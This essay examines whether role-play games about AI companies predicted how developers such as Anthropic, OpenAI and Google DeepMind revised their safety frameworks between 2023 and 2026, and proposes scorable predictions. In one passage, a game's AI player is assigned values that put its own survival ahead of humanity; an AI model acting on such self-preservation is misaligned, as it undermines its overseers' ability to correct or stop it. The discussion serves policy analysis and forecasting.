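# Did AI role-play games predict how developers changed their safety commitments?

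## Safety frameworks and the games in which players run AI companies

Since September 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have published policies on how they will handle the worst things those models might make possible, such as a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. In these policies, the companies promise to test new models for dangerous abilities and to hold a model back until certain protections are ready. No law required the first policies, and the companies can rewrite them, which they have done many times.

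Over roughly the same period, researchers and officials have played games in which some participants run AI companies. The players tend to abandon their promises to put safety first once a rival gets close, and many people expect the real companies to do the same. That expectation can now be checked against about three years of rewritten policies.

### What a safety framework promises

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do about the results. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI deals with lesser harms through other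 policies.

The central promises in a framework are conditional commitments, which have the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y first". X is a capability threshold, the level of ability that triggers the commitment. Y consists mostly of safeguards, the security and misuse protections that the framework requires once a model crosses the threshold.

For example, a model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice with only basic technical training in the field meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI measures that help against what the same person could do with the tools available in 2021, so a model that only repeats a textbook does not count. The company tests its models for this ability during development and before release. If a model has the ability, OpenAI promises to protect it from theft while developing it, and to keep it from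 outside users until the safeguards against misuse meet a set standard. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends what the model needs. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

A higher threshold, "Critical", covers a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could produce a biological agent from start to finish without human help. OpenAI has not yet specified safeguards for that level, and it promises to halt further development until it has.

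Anthropic's log of its policy versions still includes a non-binding description, from October 2024, of the safeguards it was then building (Anthropic, 2026). It planned four layers of protection against misuse: different access rules for different users, software that screens questions and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterward, and a rapid response to jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its restrictions. To prevent theft, it planned, among other measures, to require several people's approval for access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

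A developer can loosen a promise like OpenAI's by raising the threshold, testing less often, accepting weaker safeguards, or replacing the duty to wait with an intention to consider waiting. The document keeps its title and looks much the same after any of these changes, so the wording of each version matters.

Safety frameworks are often vaguely worded. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve frameworks with 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are not surprising in a field this young, since those industries have had decades to work out their practices. The paper's more troubling finding is that phrases like "as appropriate" make it hard for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept a commitment.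 It is usually easier to show that a developer changed a commitment between two versions of its framework than to show that it broke one.

A framework covers a developer's models in general. To learn about a particular model, outsiders depend on its system card (some companies call it a model card), which is published with the model and reports its tests and safeguards. In February 2026, for instance, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged in the system card that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Without a system card, nobody outside the company could know how close the model had come to the threshold.

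### The versions from 2023 to 2026

| Developer | Framework | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 (19 September 2023), 2.0 (15 October 2024), 2.1 (31 March 2025), 2.2 (14 May 2025), 3.0 (24 February 2026), 3.1 (2 April 2026), 3.2 (29 April 2026), 3.3 (26 May 2026) |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Beta (18 December 2023), 2 (15 April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 (17 May 2024), 2.0 (4 February 2025), 3.0 (22 September 2025), 3.1 (17 April 2026) |
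| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, from 2026 the Advanced AI Scaling Framework | First version (3 February 2025), 1.1 (14 July 2025), 2 (7 April 2026) |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Draft (by March 2025), full version (20 August 2025) |

Most of these dates come from the developers themselves, including OpenAI (2023) and Google DeepMind (2025). The date of Meta's first version comes from an index of company policies by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A copy of the index survives in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*. xAI still had only a draft when METR (2025) counted twelve published policies in March 2025. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to early June 2026, graded xAI's August 2025 text.

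California law now requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that also calls for a framework. In response, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for regulators in March 2026, and OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework for them in May. The companies' older policies remain in place. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach. It was applying that framework in August, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in a coming model.

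### The White House and Seoul pledges

Two shared pledges underlie the individual policies. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by a group of leading AI companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The text, which OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces in full, has eight points. The companies agreed, for example, to have people inside and outside the firm attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), to protect unreleased model weights, and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. The text contains no commitment to write a safety framework, no thresholds and no promise to hold a model back.

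In the pledge, the companies committed to publish a report with every significant new public release within its scope. Each report should cover the safety tests, including tests for dangerous capabilities where publishing them would be responsible, as well as the model's important limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Much of what a system card contains matches this list.

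The July text applies only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. If the frontier moves, a company that releases its own best model while trailing a competitor does not have to report on it. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), a September version for companies that joined later, closes this gap by comparing each new model with the same company's previous best. Both versions were to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

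No one was responsible for checking whether companies kept their White House commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the signatories on what they had publicly done, and the scores ranged from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. The paper describes the lack of monitoring as a basic design flaw and adds that vague wording often makes it unclear what a company would have to do to satisfy a commitment.

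The second pledge required much more. Sixteen companies, including all five developers in the table, signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025, though several missed that date. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless adequately reduced, explain how the company chose them, and describe what the company would do if a model reached one. The signatories also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold.

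Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks by then, and Google DeepMind (2024) had published its first four days earlier. Meta and xAI had none.

The Seoul text on reporting is broader and less definite than the White House one. The companies promised to be open with the public about how they carried out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They also reaffirmed that they would publicly report what their models can and cannot do. The text does not require a report to appear on the day of a release.

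The Seoul pledge also allows a company's approach to "evolve" if the company is open about the change and gives its reasons in public updates. Each company sets its own thresholds, so it can move them under these conditions without breaking the pledge. An unannounced change is harder to reconcile with the text. Neither pledge makes an exception for a company whose competitors press ahead.

### Why people play games about AI companies

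A tabletop exercise is a facilitated role-play in which teams act as companies or governments and make decisions turn by turn. Armed forces have long used such exercises to rehearse wars, and emergency planners use them to prepare for floods and epidemics. In exercises about AI, such as Intelligence Rising, a team might run a leading American developer, its closest competitor, or the government of the United States or China. In a typical design, the facilitator describes the state of the world, and each team decides how to divide its money, staff and computing power between more capable models and safety research, whether to release the models it has, and whether to bargain with other teams. The facilitator then works out the consequences and moves the clock forward, often by months or years. A developer player is a participant who plays an AI company or its leader.

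The usual ways of studying companies work badly for AI developers. Nobody can run an experiment on OpenAI and Google, and they make their most important decisions in private. Some of the choices that matter most, such as what to do with a model that can largely automate AI research, have hardly come up yet. An analyst working alone can reason about what each company ought to do, but also has to invent the competitors' moves, and can easily invent convenient ones. In a game, other people choose those moves, and they have their own plans and an interest in thwarting their rivals.

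There are also good reasons to doubt that the games predict what developers will do. A player who abandons a safety promise loses nothing, whereas a real chief executive has to face employees, customers, regulators and possibly a court, so the games could overstate how readily companies abandon their promises. They could also understate it, because players have no investors to satisfy or payroll to meet and so may feel less commercial pressure. The designers also choose which moves exist and what counts as winning, and a game that rewards the first team to reach the most advanced technology will tend to produce races.

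Games also compress years into an afternoon. That suits dramatic decisions, such as whether to launch immediately, but leaves little time for players to revise a policy gradually. Anthropic issued eight versions of its policy in under three years.

### The expectation under test

The expectation has two parts. The first is that developers will weaken their safety commitments, either by making them less binding or by dropping them. The second is that they will do so because of competition, when a rival is close behind or already ahead and keeping a commitment would mean losing ground.

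A company might weaken its safety commitments on paper without pressure from rivals. It might drop a required test because the test turned out to measure nothing useful, or remove a clause because a new law covers the same ground. A company under heavy competition might also tighten its commitments, to win over cautious customers or to head off regulation.

The second part is much harder to establish because developers choose which reasons they publish. A company may cite lessons learned when its real worry was a competitor, or it may blame competitors for a change it wanted anyway. Timing is limited evidence, because new models now appear so often that almost any revision falls close to another company's launch. A framework provides better evidence if it makes a safeguard depend on what other companies do.

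The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some cited conditions tied to competitors. If so, the games predicted the general direction correctly for at least one kind of promise. But someone who had never seen a tabletop exercise could have guessed that some of these promises would soften, because they were voluntary, the companies could rewrite them, and for most of the period nobody had the power to enforce them. Better evidence that the games were predictive would be correct forecasts of something more specific, such as which promises the companies would weaken, how they would do it, and whether they would do it openly.

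## What players running AI companies did in the games

Much of the published evidence about developer players comes from Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise that three researchers ran 43 times between September 2020 and July 2024. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2025) reports that no team that built the most advanced AI in any of the 43 games held it back because it might be unsafe. The game's rules contributed to this result.

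### How a game works

The game began in 2017 as a free-form role-play. Players picked their own roles and could attempt almost anything, and a facilitator decided what happened. After about 30 events, *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reported that the free-form games varied too much for patterns to be easy to find. Later versions have fixed rules.

The 43 games usually had four teams, two representing the U.S. and Chinese governments and two representing technology companies, such as Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent. Each team usually had two or three players. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* reports that a full session takes four to five hours. A briefing for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, allows for four to six turns, each representing about two years.

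Each turn, a team negotiates with the others and then chooses two policy actions. These are open-ended, so a company might lobby a government, hire away a rival's researchers, hack another team or propose a treaty. A company that uses one action to set up a joint safety institute has only one left for everything else.

Each team also decides what its researchers will work on. The game has a technology tree, a chart of which advances a team needs before it can attempt others. One branch covers AI that handles language and models the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Basic research unlocks the next level of a branch, and teams can then develop applications that bring money or power. In the briefing's example, a team with an early language model can build a text-completion product that adds to its budget, or automated propaganda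 that adds to its "soft power" (its influence over others). Teams can also assign researchers to safety.

The fourth and highest level is radically transformative AI (RTAI), which would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. It is either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in this game means a single system that pursues goals on its own, or a broad collection of AI services that together can do as much.

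All teams commit to their moves before they see anyone else's. The facilitator then resolves all the moves together, often with dice, which succeed on a five or a six. Teams can keep research secret. According to the briefing, they can also keep one of their two policy actions secret, but the other must be public. A company can therefore announce a safety project and secretly pursue a dangerous technology in the same turn.

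A team wins if it safely develops RTAI. It can also win by holding a three-point lead over every other team for a full turn in money, military power, cyber power or soft power. Everyone loses if a team develops RTAI without sufficient safety measures, or if global stability falls to zero. Stability starts at 7 out of 10 and can drop to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mostly because of unaddressed harms from AI and hostile acts between the United States and China.

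When a team is ready to deploy RTAI, a dice roll determines whether the system is safe. A team usually has to roll even if it has done everything it can. The facilitators judged for themselves how much safety a team had achieved, and their methods differed slightly.

More than one team often reaches RTAI on the final turn. Each team rolls separately, and a single unsafe system causes a bad ending. If two companies each had a hypothetical 70% chance of deploying a safe system, both systems would be safe only 49% of the time. If one company held back, the chance of avoiding an unsafe system would rise to 70%, but the other company would win.

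### Where the findings come from

The three facilitators ran 20, 19 and 15 of the games, some jointly. They had helped design the game, and they wrote the paper with a fourth researcher who had not facilitated any games. They drew on almost 200 hours of play.

The written records cover less than half of the games. After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form describing what happened and ranking eleven themes, such as espionage and agreements between companies, by prominence. Facilitators completed 17 of these forms. They also wrote a report for the client for about a quarter of the games.

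The fourth researcher then led a structured elicitation, a procedure for collecting expert judgements consistently. He gave each facilitator a summary of their own forms as a reminder. Each facilitator separately listed answers to three questions, one of them about recurring storylines and behaviour. The facilitators then met to group the answers and discuss them.

This procedure makes it harder for one person's favourite story to dominate. It does not produce counts, and most of the findings use words such as "often" and "usually". The three facilitators acknowledge that their agreement is weaker evidence because they had been exchanging lessons for years.

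The timing is better for a test of foresight. The paper lists 43 games, 37 of which took place before Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. The journal received the paper in September 2024, a month before Anthropic issued version 2.0 of its policy, although the final text dates from February 2025. The players could not have been imitating the companies' revisions, because those came later.

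### What the company teams did

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that when teams made all their research public, the company teams almost always tried to advance faster than each other. They poached researchers and favoured projects that would increase their capacity for more research. Avin and colleagues had seen similar behaviour in a small number of earlier games with fixed rules. In almost all of those games, players put as much research effort as they could into more advanced technology, even when they were unsure of its value and earlier advances had proved risky.

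Safety work tended to come late. Companies pursuing RTAI put most of their researchers into basic research to unlock the next level quickly. When RTAI was close, they prepared to deploy it while hurriedly assigning people to the safety technologies they lacked and urging other teams to do the same. Other companies tried to persuade governments to fund safety work or coordinate its funding, so that they would not have to pay for it all themselves.

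Relying on other teams' safety research is a reasonable way to play, because a team that does its own has fewer people working on capabilities, and its rivals benefit too if it shares the results. The facilitators expect some companies and states to take advantage of others' safety research in reality too, and argue that someone should fund it anyway.

American companies were in a strong position to ask for government help. They often wanted something in return for cooperating, such as lighter regulation. When they formed partnerships with the government late in a game, they often kept the final decision on whether to deploy RTAI.

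In these negotiations, the companies spent a good deal of time telling governments how important AI safety was. An earlier version of the paper, quoted by Axios, describes companies "emphasizing safety to governments but often deprioritizing it internally". The journal version calls them hypocritical for cutting corners near the end of the game after arguing for safety. The companies still did some safety work, though they gave it much lower priority than their statements to governments suggested. They assigned some researchers to safety projects, occasionally in coordination with each other, or founded a joint safety organisation with a government.

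Deception was common among all kinds of teams. In most games, players secretly used underhanded tactics while publicly presenting themselves as honest and criticising other teams' ethics. American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did. The players of the Chinese company tended to sit with the players of the Chinese government and plan their turns together, although nobody had told them to.

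Some of the deception involved written promises. As an example of a move players make, Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Microsoft signing a treaty that bars frontier research until all safety research is complete, then doing frontier research in secret. They do not count how often companies did this. Agreements to slow down or to develop RTAI jointly were rare, and parties often defected from them. Under an optional rule, the facilitator privately asked each party whether it would comply or try to cheat, and told it how easy cheating would be given the effort put into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity chose to cheat, but that team could be a government rather than a company.

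Players representing the American government often wanted a technology company to develop autonomous weapons, which led to arguments within the company team. The company sometimes refused, but in quite a few games it agreed in exchange for government resources, and many times it did the work secretly. Agreeing resembled a company abandoning a policy under outside pressure, although the pressure came from a customer rather than a rival.

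Audits of the companies might have exposed some of the secret work, but players rarely made them a priority. The players running governments share responsibility for this, since governments could have demanded audits.

The firmest finding is that no team delayed deploying RTAI because of imminent safety concerns. In almost all games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy it the option of waiting, and many players knew about those concerns before the game.

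Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not say how many teams faced this choice. A few games ended before anyone reached RTAI because one team had gained a decisive advantage, and in others several teams reached it together. Still, the result is unlikely to be luck. If 30 teams had the choice and each had a 10% chance of waiting, the chance that all 30 would deploy is about 4%.

The finding covers only RTAI, so it does not show that the companies would have rushed out every earlier product or refused a short delay to finish a test. The games do contain a hint that attention to safety can also weaken gradually, because players sometimes took strong action on AI safety in the early turns and then turned to other goals. The facilitators treat this mainly as a warning about governments, which may become complacent after a burst of activity.

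### Champions of safety and pauses

In almost every game, at least one team pushed for AI safety. Some started only halfway through, perhaps as the players began to see the danger. These teams often helped steer the game toward a safer deployment, but they could not guarantee a good ending.

A government could also be the safety champion. Players acting as the Chinese government tended to prioritize aligned AI, meaning AI with appropriate values built in. The facilitators saw players portray companies as generally less responsible than either government, especially near the end of a game. They also suspect that some champions were following their own convictions rather than playing their roles, or cynically using safety to gain soft power. A company that campaigns for safety to gain influence could easily neglect it in private.

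Players sometimes paused development before anyone reached RTAI, which left time to check whether the technology was safe. These pauses frequently led to better outcomes and often prevented a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider such caution "perhaps less realistic". They do not report how often players paused or whether companies or governments proposed the pauses.

The pauses are compatible with the finding that nobody delayed deployment. A team that stops early gives up research it has not done yet and keeps its place in the race if its rivals stop too, whereas a team that refuses to deploy finished RTAI gives up the win. Avin and colleagues noticed that players agreed on safety more easily when they started cooperating early or recognised a common threat, such as an unsafe technology close to completion. The games therefore give more reason to doubt a developer's promise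 to hold back a finished model on its own than to doubt an early pause that its rivals join.

### Reasons for doubt

Role-play has some record of predicting real decisions. Avin and colleagues cite research in which people tried to forecast what the parties to a conflict would do. Both experts and novices did badly when they only imagined themselves in someone else's position. Groups that acted out the conflict came much closer to the real decisions. But a game about AI companies can't be checked against a finished conflict, and many players in the early games had only a vague idea of what the head of a technology company or an AI laboratory cares about or can do.

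Intelligence Rising is also primarily a teaching tool. Its designers wanted to show participants how quickly AI might advance, and they made progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality. They also built the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, which partly explains why the facilitators report that companies raced.

The rules also affect the finding about deployment. Teams often reach RTAI on the final turn, when they can't postpone deployment to a later one. A real company that waits three months may lose revenue and perhaps its lead, but it still exists in the fourth month, so the game greatly exaggerates the downside of waiting. However, no team waited, even though a player who deploys unsafe RTAI loses along with everyone else, which gave teams with poor odds a reason to wait even on the final turn.

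Relying on facilitators' memories affects some findings more than others. A facilitator might well forget a dull turn in which a company paid for some safety research but remember a betrayal in the closing minutes, which could exaggerate how deceitful the companies were. Three facilitators are much less likely to have forgotten a team that could have won but chose not to for the sake of safety.

The choice of players is harder to assess. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk, and most of the other groups came through word of mouth. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Most participants were fairly young, well educated and well off, and lived in Europe or North America.

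People who worry about AI should be more willing than most to delay a dangerous system, so it is striking that they didn't. But players were told to act as their character might, and someone who believes that Alphabet would never wait will not wait when playing Alphabet. In that case, the games show how people concerned about AI risk expect AI companies to behave. Four of the games were for AI companies, whose employees might have known more about how the companies would act, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues report the results of all the groups together.

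The company teams represented large, established firms. The facilitators admit that startups were doing much of the most innovative work, and that startups entered the game only as sudden outside events. They chose Microsoft largely because it had invested in OpenAI. A player running Microsoft had no particular reason to think about what OpenAI had promised the public, or about employees who had joined a company because of its stated mission. By March 2025, Axios was naming OpenAI and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, as examples of firms that players represent.

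In 2023, the designers also added a "policy tree" that reflects newer research on how to govern the most advanced AI. The paper excludes every game that used it, which keeps the 43 games comparable but removes those in which players had the most developed set of policies. If those policies made companies more cautious, or gave them more promises that they could break, the published findings would not show it.

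### Other games with AI companies in them

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, runs an exercise based on its scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI that improves itself becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. The exercise moves much faster than Intelligence Rising. The AI researcher Steven Adler, who took part in a session with about a dozen people, says each 30-minute round covered a few months. The scenario in the *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, starts in January 2028, just after a leading American company has built an AI that can do the work of a remote employee.

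The exercise includes roles for both the leading company's leadership and its safety team, so the leaders may have to overrule someone to press ahead. This could make companies behave differently than in the 2020 version of Intelligence Rising, where each company had a chief executive and a head of its AI laboratory but nobody whose job was safety.

The exercise also has a player for the AI. Adler played this role and rolled dice at the start to determine the AI's values. His AI was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity, so the danger was present before the company made its first decision. In Intelligence Rising, the safety roll comes after a team has decided to deploy. Adler's account is useful for understanding how the exercise works, but it covers one session from the AI's side, so it is little help in judging whether company players keep their promises.

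Other groups have adapted the exercise. *AGI × Animals Wargame* includes roles for leading AI developers alongside governments, food companies and animal advocates. Nineteen leaders of the animal movement took part in Warsaw in September 2025. The game's main results are about animal welfare, which repeatedly lost priority to great-power moves and food shortages.

In some of the best-known exercises about advanced AI, nobody plays an AI developer. In the "Day After" series run by RAND, an American research organisation, participants act as senior American officials and advise the president on how to respond. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one scenario, in which China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months, and then a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support. Participants often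 favoured more investment and looser energy regulation to help AI companies progress.

In the RAND scenario, the company asks the government for help, much as companies in Intelligence Rising did. RAND's researchers wrote that request into the scenario, so it isn't evidence of what a developer player would choose to do.

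## Turning the games' results into predictions that can be scored

Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran Intelligence Rising to explore plausible futures and make people more aware of the risks of advanced AI. They hoped to offer policymakers "valuable foresight", but they published no forecast of what real AI companies would do and attached no dates or probabilities to anything the players did. To test the games against events, someone has to turn descriptions of past play into statements about the future and decide what would prove each one wrong.

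The general prediction is that developers weaken their safety commitments when rivals start to catch up. It counts as a hit if a developer weakens a commitment and there is good evidence that a competitor was the reason, and as a partial hit if the developer weakens a commitment but that evidence is missing. It counts as a miss if the developer keeps or tightens the commitment while a rival catches up. This prediction can easily score at least a partial hit, because a company that revises its policy every few months will eventually weaken something. The games also support five narrower predictions, which are easier to get wrong.

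### The five predictions

| Prediction | What must hold first | Hit | Partial hit | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay: given an explicit choice, a developer deploys rather than waits for safety reasons | A finished model, a serious safety concern and a real option to wait | The developer releases the model with the concern unresolved | The developer gives up a promise to wait before the choice arises | The developer holds the model back from general release because of the concern |
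| Say-do gap: developers stress safety to outsiders and give it low priority inside | Evidence from inside the company, such as budgets, emails or testimony, for a hit or a miss | Safety work gets clearly less staff, time or computing power than the company led outsiders to believe | The company's visible conduct falls short of its public statements | The inside evidence matches the statements |
| Secret breach: the promise stays on paper while the developer breaks it in secret | A promise in force, and some way for a breach to come to light | The developer hides a breach of an unchanged promise | The developer breaks the promise openly, or rewrites it without mentioning the change | The developer openly rewrites the promise before acting against it |
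| Late safety: developers put off safety work until just before deployment | A record of when the work took place | The developer starts work shortly before release that it could have done much earlier | The work, or the report on it, arrives after release | The developer finishes the work well before it is needed |
| Cost shifting: developers try to have governments or rivals share the cost of safety | A safeguard that the developer has promised or already pays for | The developer asks governments or rivals to take on part of the cost | The developer drops the safeguard, or reserves the right to, because rivals do not have it | The developer keeps paying whatever others do |

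A prediction is untested if its condition has not occurred. A prediction can also be right for one company and wrong for another, so each event needs its own score.

The no-delay prediction is the boldest, because the facilitators reported no exceptions to it. But it concerned RTAI, and its strict form is untested because no real company has yet had to decide whether to release such a system. The version in the table applies the prediction to the best models so far, where a company loses much less by waiting than the players did. If that version fails, it would show that the finding does not carry over to today's models, but developers might still refuse to delay releasing RTAI.

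Outsiders rarely see how a company divides its staff and computing power, so most evidence for a say-do gap will support only a partial hit. A breach that stays secret also leaves no public evidence, so a clean public record does not count against the secret-breach prediction. If a developer openly rewrites its promise, that is evidence against the prediction, because the developer has escaped the promise without secrecy.

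The prediction that developers leave safety work until late would be better supported if a company knew a year ahead that it would need certain security work or safeguards, but left them until the final weeks before release. The date of the last test is not enough, because developers can run some tests only on a finished model, and those will always fall near the release.

The table limits the cost-shifting prediction to safeguards the developer has promised or already pays for. If every call for public money counted, the prediction would be too easy to confirm, because a company gives up nothing by urging the government to fund safety research.

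Anyone who extracts predictions from the games in late 2026 already knows much of what happened and could choose only the findings that came true. One way to guard against this is to keep predictions that look unlikely to have come true, such as the prediction that companies would secretly break their commitments. Companies that can rewrite their commitments have less reason to break them in secret.

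### Which events can test foresight

Gruetzemacher and colleagues first posted their paper online on 4 October 2024. Only events after that date can test whether the games predicted what companies did. Earlier events can show whether the games are consistent with what companies did, but the facilitators could have had those events in mind when they described the games. The journal version of February 2025 does not move the cutoff, because the October text already contains all five findings.

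Anthropic's version 2.0, the earliest revision of any of the five companies' frameworks, came eleven days later. All the revisions can therefore be used to test whether the games predicted changes, unlike a broken promise from the spring of 2024, which came too early.

### No framework to rewrite

Players could sign treaties, found joint safety organisations, make speeches and assign researchers, but the published games gave them no safety framework with a capability threshold they could raise or a required test they could drop. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention the real frameworks only in a footnote, where they complain that the three "purportedly safest" companies had each proposed a different approach and had made little visible progress in coordinating them.

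No player could raise a threshold, so when a developer does, the games can earn a partial hit for the direction but hardly a full hit. This restriction also affects the secret-breach prediction. The facilitators' example of a secretly broken promise was a treaty, which binds a company to other parties and which it usually can't amend alone. A company can change its own safety framework, so players with that kind of promise might have edited it instead of secretly breaking it.

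### Does role-play predict real decisions?

In 1999, the New Zealand government split up its electricity generator, and a competitor, Contact Energy, wanted to know how the new companies would behave. Contact's executives role-played the new companies' managers in a series of trading simulations. The results were so far from what the executives expected that they ignored them, but one of Contact's managers later said that the exercise "had already foretold the future".

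Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, tells this story and then tests the method on six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise, including a nurses' strike, a pay dispute in American football and an argument among managers over investment in a steel plant. Everyone had to pick the actual decision from the same list of possibilities. Twenty-one game theorists made forecasts using their expertise, and 290 people without special knowledge used their judgement. Another 933 people, mostly students, acted out the conflicts in groups. Each of them read a description of one role and then of the conflict, before meeting the other characters to settle it.

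The role-plays produced the actual decision 64% of the time. The game theorists were right 37% of the time and the people using unaided judgement 28%, while picking at random would have been right 27% of the time.

Some critics suggested that Green had chosen conflicts that did not suit game theory. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) therefore added three conflicts of the kinds game theorists had chosen to study: a dispute over one employee's pay grade, a telecommunications takeover, and the 1975 confrontation between Iraq and Syria over the water of the Euphrates. Across eight conflicts in which the parties interacted, role-play was right 62% of the time. Game theorists and people using unaided judgement were each right 31% of the time, compared with 28% for chance. The most common result of several role-plays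 was right for seven of the eight conflicts.

Acting out the roles in a conflict predicts decisions better than imagining oneself in another person's position. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2009) asked 27 naval postgraduates and 103 students to imagine themselves in the roles for nine conflicts. The postgraduates were right 31% of the time and the students 33%, while groups that acted out the roles were right 60% of the time. An analyst who asks what she would do as the head of OpenAI should therefore not expect to do much better than chance.

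These differences are large, but they come from a small circle of researchers. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong (2002) answered reviewers who had complained of small samples, inconsistent procedures and the risk that participants did what the experimenters hoped. He argued, for instance, that a survey of experts needs only five to 20 people, because each draws on knowledge of the way many other people behave. Armstrong was not a neutral judge, since the role-play results for four of the six original conflicts came from his own earlier work. He had also told Green, with the journal editor's permission, that the paper would be accepted if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers' substantive concerns.

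Green acknowledges that eight conflicts is a small sample and that he and his colleagues wrote most of the lists of possible decisions after the conflicts ended. Someone who knows the outcome may write a list that makes the actual decision easier to spot. But the game theorists chose from the same lists, so this doesn't easily explain why role-players did twice as well.

One of the original six conflicts is especially relevant to AI companies, though Green left it out of the later comparison. The board of a pharmaceutical company had to decide what to do about one of its drugs, Panalba, and nobody in the role-play represented the consumers. The role-players were right 76% of the time, but the game theorists did slightly better, at 84%. Green notes that the real decision-makers acted in their own interest, as simple economic theory would assume. Armstrong set this case aside because it involved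 no interaction between opposing parties. Without this case, the game theorists did no better than chance.

Rewriting a safety framework looks more like the Panalba decision than like a strike, because a company's leaders decide among themselves and the people a dangerous model might harm take no part. Role-play's advantage should be greater when a company bargains with a government or responds to a competitor's launch. Green's results therefore support the cost-shifting prediction, which comes from negotiations between players, more than they support any prediction about how a company will edit its own policy.

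There are other reasons not to apply the 62% figure to Intelligence Rising. Green's groups had to settle one dispute, with most of the facts in front of them, whereas the AI games covered about a decade of invented history. Avin and colleagues say that role-play works best when people expect large changes, and many edits to a framework are small. In their early free-form games, they also suggested that players make one action in ten something they thought had only a 10% chance of happening. This is a sensible way to explore possible futures, but it makes any single game a poor forecast. Patterns that recur across many games deserve more trust, as Green's combined forecasts suggest.

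### What the games have to beat

The simplest baseline for judging the games' predictions is to always predict that safety commitments will weaken. This doesn't require a game or a theory of how AI companies behave, and it will score well if most changes to the frameworks are weakenings.

Mathematical models of an AI race are a stronger rival to the games. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI (this is Stuart Armstrong, not the forecasting researcher). Each team can improve its chance of finishing first by skimping on safety precautions. The model finds the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own level of precaution. More teams, or more hostility between them, can make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. In the model, the danger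 also rises when teams know more about each other.

The model appeared eleven years before the paper on the games and implies that close competition leads developers to cut corners. It also makes some predictions that the games don't, such as that safety commitments should weaken more as more companies reach the frontier. Later models point in a similar direction. *Competitively irresponsible* (2025) argues that a high degree of recklessness is a robust result when a technology might "blow up" but also gives its developer a large competitive advantage. A RAND model suggests that incentives will keep favouring faster development until there are ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the global risks.

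Race models treat safety as a quantity that a team can reduce. They do not predict whether a company will announce the reduction, hide it, or ask a government to pay for the missing part. The games can therefore add to race models by predicting a say-do gap, secret breach and cost shifting. A race model would have led to much the same expectation of no delay and late safety.

Anyone who warned in 2023 that companies would weaken their voluntary policies has, in one respect, an even better claim to have predicted the changes. Such a critic was writing about the actual documents and could see that each company had kept the power to amend its own. But a general warning that voluntary commitments erode is the same as the flat guess, only made earlier. To beat the games, the critic would need to have said something about which promises would be dropped or weakened first, or how.

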